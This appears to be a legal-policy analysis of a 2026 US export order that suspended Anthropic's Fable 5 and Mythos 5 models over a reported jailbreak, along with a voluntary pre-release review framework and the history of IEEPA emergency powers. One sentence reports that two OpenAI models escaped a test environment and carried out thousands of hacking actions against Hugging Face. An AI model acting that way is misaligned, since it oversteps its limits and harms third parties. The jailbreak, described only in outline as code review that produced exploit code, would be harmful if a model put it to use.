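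David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chairs a presidential advisory council, gave the administration's account on social media. He claimed that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyberweapon. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government reported it, and officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration issued the order "reluctantly", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. White House officials also described the order as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

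Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This might explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as the model with the reported jailbreak.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its June 12 statement. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to review code and fix the flaws. The company said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

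Anthropic's later post was more detailed and slightly less favourable to the company. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they all produced the same demonstration.

Those were Anthropic's own tests, but outside experts mostly supported its view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, examined the finding and told Kahn (2026) that the technique was easy, but she thought Fable 5's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk from attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

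According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". But strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, and on June 12 officials could not know whether a narrow jailbreak would lead someone to a broader one.

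The public evidence favours Anthropic on the severity of the jailbreak. The government has offered no comparable tests to show that the technique unlocked anything unusual. It is harder to settle whether Amodei refused to act, because neither of Anthropic's statements addresses the claim directly. The company could have been right about the danger and still unwise to turn down a request for a fix.

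During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government can reasonably claim that its order produced a fix within three weeks, but it has not shown that the fix removed an ability that attackers could not get elsewhere.

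### Whether remote use is an export

Customers use Fable 5 over the internet. They send a prompt to servers that run the model and receive an answer. The order was lawful only if that exchange, or something in it, was an export under ECRA and the regulations.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's best general argument, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. But it is difficult to identify what crosses the border.

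A model's weights are the easiest part of it to treat as controlled technology, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But customers never receive them. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them, and might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that being able to access technology does not count as a release if nothing reveals the technology to the person. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

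In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls unless the user received technology or source code. Mayer Brown says those opinions were still on BIS's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's power to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have that power. Courts are often reluctant to infer much from a bill that has not become law, but BIS would have a harder time explaining its own published opinions.

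Someone can use distillation to train a competing model by sending an existing model many questions and training on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The department could therefore argue that access to a model eventually gives away its technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. It would be odd to treat distillation, which is also laborious and imperfect, more strictly.

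The government has a better argument about some of the model's answers. The export regulations define technology by its content, so instructions for making a controlled item can need a licence whether an engineer or an AI model wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. In at least one category, each model produced information that probably fell under a related set of controls on military technology. The testers used plain questions and no jailbreaks, but they did not build anything to check that the information was correct.

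According to the essay, the exporter is the company that runs the model. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so a company might be liable even if a user tricked the model. If that is right, every frontier developer may already be exporting controlled information without a licence. That is a problem for a general rule, but Commerce wrote to only one company.

The June letter covered the two models as a whole instead of taking this narrower route. Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled item the models would help someone develop, produce or use. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with controlled technology. A licence requirement for answers that help people exploit software flaws would have been easier to defend, although Anthropic might have struggled to separate those answers from help with routine repairs.

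The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument would be awkward to combine with a claim that the company has not exported the model. The claim depends on customers never receiving the model, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic has published it.

### The military-intelligence ground

The department's choice of section 744.22 raised further problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the section's controls to carry out ECRA's instructions about foreign military intelligence services, as it explained in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The controls apply to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a group of countries under heavier sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea.

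The narrow definition of a military-intelligence "end use" covers work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other military items in support of an intelligence unit. Searching a bank's software for flaws would not obviously qualify. But BIS can also act on the risk that an item will reach an intelligence unit such as Russia's GRU, whatever the unit does with it.

This gives the department some support for acting beyond the listed countries. Russian or Chinese officers could open accounts through a third country and lie about who they are. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern. But section 744.22 allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", and the order covered every foreigner, including Canadian programmers and Anthropic's foreign researchers. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that.

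The order also offered little protection against espionage. The R Street Institute observes that it would not have stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible three days after the order, before its text was public. The Harvard essay, written when the letter was available, called the basis "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement looks more accurate for ordinary customers using the model remotely. The department had a respectable case for controlling weights and certain outputs, but neither would have justified an order this broad.

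### Kessler's testimony

At the House Foreign Affairs Committee's July hearing on BIS's budget, Kessler confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review and said that none was required, according to S&P Global.

Kessler's answer is correct for section 744.22 but problematic for section 4817, where identifying a technology is by definition an interagency task. Unless officials had already completed that task for a category that included the two models, the testimony undermines one of the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter.

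Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI.

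Members of both parties raised concerns about BIS. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

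### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers.

Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* quotes Legion as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that it could not regain the ground it lost to competitors while the model was unavailable. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued.

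In its complaint, Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and IEEPA, and that the models and their answers were protected informational materials. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. That argument was probably weaker than it sounds, because section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, even one that isn't on the control list. But Legion had a strong argument that remote access was outside that jurisdiction.

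The court never decided the case. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has ruled on that question for export controls on AI models.

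HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may serve companies better than a lawsuit. It probably did for Anthropic, which had its models back before a court would likely have ruled. But cooperation also makes courts less likely to ever test such orders. The company with the most at stake has to stay on good terms with the officials who can restore its business, and a customer's lawsuit can end as soon as those officials restore it.

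### The order on five measures of accountability

The table scores the order by the protections Anthropic received.

| Feature | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | No formal warning; Sacks says officials first asked for a fix or a withdrawal | Absent, or weak if Sacks is right |
| Stated reasons | The letter cited legal provisions but gave no facts; Anthropic says it received evidence only verbally | Weak |
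| Chance to answer | Technical meeting three days after the order, then daily talks, with no set procedure | Weak before the order, substantial afterwards |
| Independent reviewer | A customer sued, but no court ruled | Absent in practice |
| Remedy | Commerce withdrew its own order, in return for commitments | None from a reviewer |

Anthropic's access to officials was the best of these protections, and it depended on the company's importance. A small developer might have waited much longer for a meeting. Customers had no part in the talks, even though the order took away a product they had paid for.

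The order took effect within a few hours at most. If it was a mistake, correcting it took 14 days for the organizations on the Mythos 5 list and 18 days for everyone else. That was faster than the 27 days it took for a judge to block one of the Pentagon's two supply chain designations, but the judge's order did not require Anthropic to promise the government anything about its future models.

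## Voluntary pre-release review backed by the threat of orders

On June 26, 2026, the day Lutnick let selected organizations resume using Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of customers. Although Anthropic was under an export order and OpenAI had received only a government request, for a few days both companies had a short list of users known to officials and no firm date for lifting the limits.

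The request came 24 days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The executive order sets no penalty for not participating, but critics argue that the June export order created one.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In early May some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump planned to sign a broader draft of the executive order later that month but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several technology executives had objected. Officials cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30.

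Section 3 of the final order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to create a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order gives a developer no right to see the reasons for a designation or to contest it.

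The same departments had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer can use it to ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", which receive the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as the wait before public release. The order does not limit how long these partners can have the model to themselves, and, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out, it contains no criteria for choosing them. Heath concludes in the Just Security essay on the "Chokepoint State" that the government and a developer could restrict a model to a chosen group indefinitely.

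Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but it does not promise that the government will never require a licence, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. They did not contradict it legally, because the Commerce Department based the June 12 letter on export control law, but the letter made the disclaimer much less reassuring to developers.

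Under Section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable against the government. If a review ran for 60 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue based on the order alone.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced on June 26 that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it was starting with a limited preview for partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

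The government issued no public order and did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for selecting them, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for documents about the review.

| Model | Government action | Restriction began | Restriction ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export control letter | June 12 | June 30 | 18 days |
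| Claude Mythos 5 | Export control letter | June 12 | June 26 for listed organizations, June 30 for others | 14 or 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited preview | June 26 | Go-ahead reported July 8 | 12 days |

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives slightly different counts of 19 days for Anthropic's shutdown and two weeks for the limited release of GPT-5.6. The 19-day count fits the return of public access on July 1.

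The twelve-day delay was about 8% of the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so the commercial cost was real but hardly crippling. The delay was also shorter than the 30 days that the order allows for government access alone. But the departments had not finished the framework in June, and OpenAI had no published rule specifying when the period had started, what could extend the restriction or what would happen when the period ended.

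All three delays came before the framework existed. OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra, by early September, and Protect Democracy told the court on September 1 that new frontier models were going through review. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell how long those reviews took or whether officials asked for changes. Supporters and critics of the framework therefore base their arguments mostly on what happened in June and July.

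### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been ready by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). At a briefing on August 4, officials told invited companies that the government would not publish the document. They also planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

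Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment where employees' access would be limited and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so no single office would be responsible for the result.

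The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials told companies that they might add these models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). For now, the exclusion is a serious gap in a scheme meant to prevent cyberattacks, because attackers can use a capable open model without any company watching. Even if open models were added, Chinese developers would have no reason to volunteer. One lobbyist said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

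The review would also come too late to prevent accidents during development, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. In one such accident, two OpenAI models that had escaped a closed test environment carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between July 9 and 13, according to an analysis by Hugging Face, the platform they attacked.

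The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official acknowledged this to Axios, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On September 1, Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. It wanted the framework's text, its legal basis and the identities of the trusted partners, and similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

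On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they included a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited FOIA's exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged communications within the government, and said it could not separate out any part for release. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

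The claim of classification is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August, though officials may have classified the document afterwards, or only a few passages may be classified. The exemption for internal communications also seems a poor fit for a finished text whose terms officials had explained to private companies. It would better fit another withheld record, a May draft of the executive order containing discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. As of early November, the framework was still secret.

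### Why a request is hard to challenge

The APA generally allows lawsuits only over "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision either determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

A request like the one to OpenAI would probably fail the second condition, because no known law required the company to agree. An NSA designation has a similar weakness. It may be the agency's final decision on whether a model is "covered", but under a voluntary scheme the developer does not have to act on it. Government lawyers could cite section 3(c) as proof, so the disclaimer that reassured developers in June would also help the government block their lawsuits.

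Judges look at practical effects as well as labels. If an official had told OpenAI in writing that refusing would lead to an export order, the company would have had a better argument that the decision was final. A polite request by phone is much harder to challenge in court, even when it comes from officials known to have recently shut down a competitor's models.

It may be unclear whom to sue. OpenAI's announcement referred to "the U.S. government" without naming an office. The Supreme Court has held that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Act usually doesn't cover White House staff who only advise the President. A court would also have little to review, because officials who make a request in a meeting may never write down their evidence or reasons.

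The developer is the natural plaintiff, but it also has the most to lose by suing. In his post about the "bad news", Altman also wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. OpenAI's customers could sue instead, but they would have to show that the government had caused their loss and that OpenAI would have given them the model if a court had ruled in their favour. They would also lack the signed letter that Legion, a legal software company, could point to when it sued over the Anthropic shutdown. The restriction on GPT-5.6 ended before a case could have got far.

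A developer might argue that officials violated the First Amendment by coercing it. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private companies to punish or suppress speech. This claim does not require final agency action, but the developer would have to prove a threat and persuade the court that releasing a model, or the model's output, is protected speech.

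Protect Democracy avoided most of these obstacles by suing for documents, because a FOIA requester does not have to show final agency action or any harm beyond being refused the records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, described the framework as a final agency decision and therefore a "textbook" public record. His point concerns disclosure, and a judge could order the government to release the framework but still hold that developers cannot sue over it.

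By the five measures of accountability, OpenAI was better off than Anthropic before the restriction began, because it discussed the launch with officials in advance and could answer their concerns. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI received written reasons. It had no independent reviewer, and its only remedy was the government's later approval.

### Why companies comply

The most obvious reason developers agree to voluntary review is fear of an export order. OpenAI accepted the request while Fable 5 was still offline. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

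The leading developers also have an unusual amount to lose from a sudden shutdown. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) notes that two of them were reportedly preparing public share offerings that could be among the largest in history. A company about to sell shares would probably accept a two-week delay rather than tell investors that the government might force it to withdraw its main product.

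But some companies may have wanted a review anyway. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI. One of its executives told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, because no laboratory should make such decisions alone. Officials with classified knowledge of attackers' methods may also find dangers that a company's testers miss, and a developer that completes the review can advertise having done so. Heath adds the less flattering motive that big developers can use the government's authority to protect their position.

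These reasons can all apply at once, so OpenAI's cooperation alone does not prove coercion. Still, Altman's post suggests the company would have preferred an open launch that day. The public evidence includes no threat. Two days before the GPT-5.6 preview, the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). No known penalty followed Meta's delay in joining. A company that openly refused a request about a particular model, as Sacks says Anthropic did, might fare much worse.

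### De facto licensing and the Chokepoint State

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government has built a licensing system without a statute. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to one, but argues that the export order, the request to OpenAI, the approval in July and the secret framework together do. Some conservatives and libertarians agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime", and he expected it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's approach.

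In an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission to act, an official can refuse it, and the company faces a penalty if it goes ahead anyway. The GPT-5.6 episode comes close to meeting the first condition, since OpenAI held back the general release until the government agreed. Nobody has shown that officials would have refused for long. The penalty is inferred from the administration's treatment of Anthropic, which the administration says was a response to a specific jailbreak. It is also unclear whether every leading developer now waits for approval. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but there is less evidence that it describes a settled system.

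Conner also warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or favour a company in which the President's family had invested. Nothing in the public record shows that either has happened, but with secret lists and no published criteria, outsiders would have trouble detecting such favouritism. Conner does not oppose all government power here, and accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

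Heath argues more broadly that officials in a "Chokepoint State" gain power by controlling access to something other people need, and use that power to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. In frontier AI, they control early access to the best models. Heath expected the order to lead the White House and the largest developers to form an alliance and write the rules together.

Three of the largest developers commented on the draft while the public could not, which supports the theory's claim about who writes the rules. Heath's fear of indefinite restriction has not come true in the known cases, where officials relaxed or lifted the limits within three weeks. The alliance is also less close than the theory suggests, since the government treated Anthropic, one of the dominant companies, more harshly than any other developer. That treatment fits Heath's point about punishing enemies better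 than the idea that the scheme protects incumbents as a group.

### Secret rules and smaller developers

In September more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that they ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left and feared secrecy would entrench the most powerful laboratories. Smaller and open-source companies had mostly been absent from the administration's discussions.

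Many of these companies will probably not face review, because the framework excludes open models and people briefed on it expected it to exclude less advanced systems too. But a small developer building a more capable closed model is at a disadvantage, because it cannot tell whether it will need to allow a month for government testing or what security it must provide, whereas Google can ask the officials it has already met. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms.

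Early access may matter more than the review. According to De Mooy, about 100 organizations had approved access, with no published way to qualify. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, a bank with early access can repair its systems before attackers get the model, while other banks have to wait. Early access could also give organizations a head start in building products. Nobody has published evidence that organizations without it lost sales or customers as a result, so the claim that the framework entrenches incumbents is plausible but untested.

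### The case for a light and secret review

Supporters can point out that the scheme was quick to set up and requires little of companies. The departments finished the framework in 60 days, faster than any of the rules in GAO's 2009 study. The law firm Latham & Watkins called the order "light-touch" in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR considered a voluntary framework a workable start, even if some people disliked the 30-day period.

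Latham & Watkins made that judgement nine days before the export order. The paperwork may still be light, but a developer now has to consider what could happen if it refuses a review. The defence is stronger on speed. Even the 12-day delay of GPT-5.6 was shorter than the usual comment period on a proposed rule, and officials ended it without a lawsuit.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them, or build safeguards that blocked those tasks and little else. Foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Even some critics accept this, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

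De Mooy notes that for decades the government published technical thresholds for export controls, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of processors, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could tell whether the rules covered them without seeing those methods. A threshold for AI would be harder to write, because hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of a key. But officials could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of each stage and the way to apply for early access without revealing test questions.

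The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the secrecy also argued that the framework was still evolving. That is a weak reason, since agencies regularly publish guidance and then revise it. Protecting the security arrangements is a better reason, because a thief would benefit from knowing where the government stores an unreleased model and how it controls access. But officials could black out those passages, as they often do in FOIA cases, and release the rest.

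Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the reviews work. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Under the proposal, a developer could release a model by default once the time limit for review expired. To delay the release further, officials would have to cite their legal authority and give reasons, which the developer could challenge in court.

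## The record of emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the President broader power over business than the government relied on for either its export letter to Anthropic or its request to OpenAI. No President is publicly known to have used IEEPA to shut off an American developer's model. But Presidents have used it for other purposes for almost 50 years, and courts have corrected some of those uses, sometimes within weeks and sometimes after a year.

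### How IEEPA works

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to narrow the president's powers under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. That act dealt with wartime commerce, but in the 1930s Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies. Presidents then used it to seize foreigners' assets, restrict exports and limit foreign investment (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). In the 1970s congressional committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which governs how emergencies begin and end, and then with IEEPA.

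To use IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. One executive order can declare the emergency, impose the restrictions and take effect the same day.

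The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting sanctions. It names people and companies on a public list and writes regulations, usually without notice and comment because it treats them as a foreign affairs function. It also grants licences, either to everyone for a type of transaction or to one applicant. People often learn they are on the list when OFAC publishes their names, since a warning would give them time to move their money. If they sue, the government can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to them.

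An emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it by publishing a notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. President Carter declared the first IEEPA emergency in November 1979, over the hostage crisis in Iran, and it is still in force. Renewal requires little more than publishing the notice on time. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that a 1995 emergency about Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House published its notice late.

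Export controls depended on emergency declarations for most of the period from 1994 to 2018. The statute behind them had expired, so Presidents kept the regulations in force under IEEPA. ECRA gave the controls a permanent basis in 2018, but President Trump still renewed the export emergency in August 2025.

### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the President does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without sending the measure to the President for signature or veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Ending an emergency against the President's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

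Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him. In April 2023 Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency, which, like the border emergency, did not rely on IEEPA. President Biden signed the resolution, having already announced that the emergency would end in May.

By September 1, 2025, Presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA and 46 were still in force, according to an update of the report by Casey and colleagues. Presidents had revoked the other 31 or let them expire, and Congress had terminated none. In January 2024, the totals were 69 declared and 39 in force. According to The Spokesman-Review, Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, under IEEPA or otherwise, between 1981 and the start of Trump's second term, and Trump declared that many in his first month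 back in office.

Congress may still be in control when an emergency lasts a long time. Some threats last for decades, and Congress has often told Presidents to impose sanctions under IEEPA. But a majority that objects to an emergency can do little. In 2025 the Senate narrowly voted to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada and Brazil, and the House did not take up either resolution that year.

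### Three early tests in court

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, had sued Iran's atomic energy agency over unpaid bills and obtained a court order holding Iranian bank assets as security. On January 19, 1981, the United States agreed to release Iran's assets and send American companies' claims to an international tribunal. The company challenged the orders that carried out the deal. The Supreme Court ruled on July 2, eight days after hearing the case.

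The Court held that IEEPA allowed the President to cancel the company's hold on the assets and transfer them. It found nothing in IEEPA that allowed him to suspend the company's lawsuit, but upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Government lawyers later cited the case to support broad emergency powers, although the justices had stressed that they were deciding as little as possible.

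The government did worse in 2020. On August 6 President Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with the Chinese owner of TikTok, a video app, and transactions related to WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The Commerce Department had 45 days to specify which transactions the bans covered. On September 19, a day before the WeChat restrictions were to begin, a judge in San Francisco blocked them at the request of a group of users. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no practical substitute for the app, and the judge found that the restrictions raised serious First Amendment questions.

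The courts in the TikTok cases relied on a limit in IEEPA itself. The Berman Amendment of 1988 prevents the President from using IEEPA to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of informational materials such as books, films and photographs. In 1994 Congress extended the amendment to cover any format or medium of transmission. A separate IEEPA clause protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

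On September 27, 2020, a judge in Washington blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads hours before it was due to start, finding that it probably violated both protections. On October 30, a judge in Philadelphia blocked further restrictions in a case brought by three people who made videos for the app. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, but both judges gave more weight to the effect on what users could share. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court issued a final ruling. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

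The 45-day delay was a large part of the reason the main restrictions in these cases never took effect. It gave users time to find lawyers and judges time to rule. Anthropic had at most a few hours in June 2026.

### The tariff case

The 2025 tariffs show what can happen when an order takes effect first and the courts finish later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2025 | President Trump orders tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing drug trafficking |
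| April 2, 2025 | Trump orders tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country, citing trade deficits |
| May 28, 2025 | The Court of International Trade rules both sets of tariffs unlawful |
| May 29, 2025 | A federal judge in Washington also rules against the tariffs; an appeals court temporarily keeps them in force |
| August 29, 2025 | The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, rules against the government by 7 to 4 |
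| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the government by 6 to 3 |
| About May 11, 2026 | Customs pays the first refunds |

The President could change the tariffs almost at will. In April 2025 he raised the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% in less than a week, and to 125% the next day. Together with the drug-trafficking tariff, this brought the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

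Five small businesses sued in the Court of International Trade on April 14, and 12 states brought a separate case. About six weeks later, the court held that IEEPA did not authorize worldwide tariffs without limits. It also held that the drug-trafficking tariffs did not "deal with" the declared threat, as IEEPA requires, because they only pressured other governments to act.

If that ruling had taken effect, the trade-deficit tariffs would have lasted about eight weeks, but higher courts paused it while the government appealed. The judge in Washington also paused a ruling in favor of two small companies, including the toy maker Learning Resources. The tariffs therefore stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and importers kept paying them for almost nine months after a court had found them unlawful.

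In arguing for the pause, the government's lawyers told the appeals court that the businesses that had sued would receive refunds with interest if they won.

#### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax, and that a tariff is a tax. IEEPA lists nine actions a President may take and does not mention tariffs or duties. The power to regulate also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading it to include taxes would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. No earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs.

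Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that a President who may ban imports should be able to take the milder step of putting tariffs on them. The majority answered that tariffs differ in kind from the powers the statute lists because they raise money from Americans.

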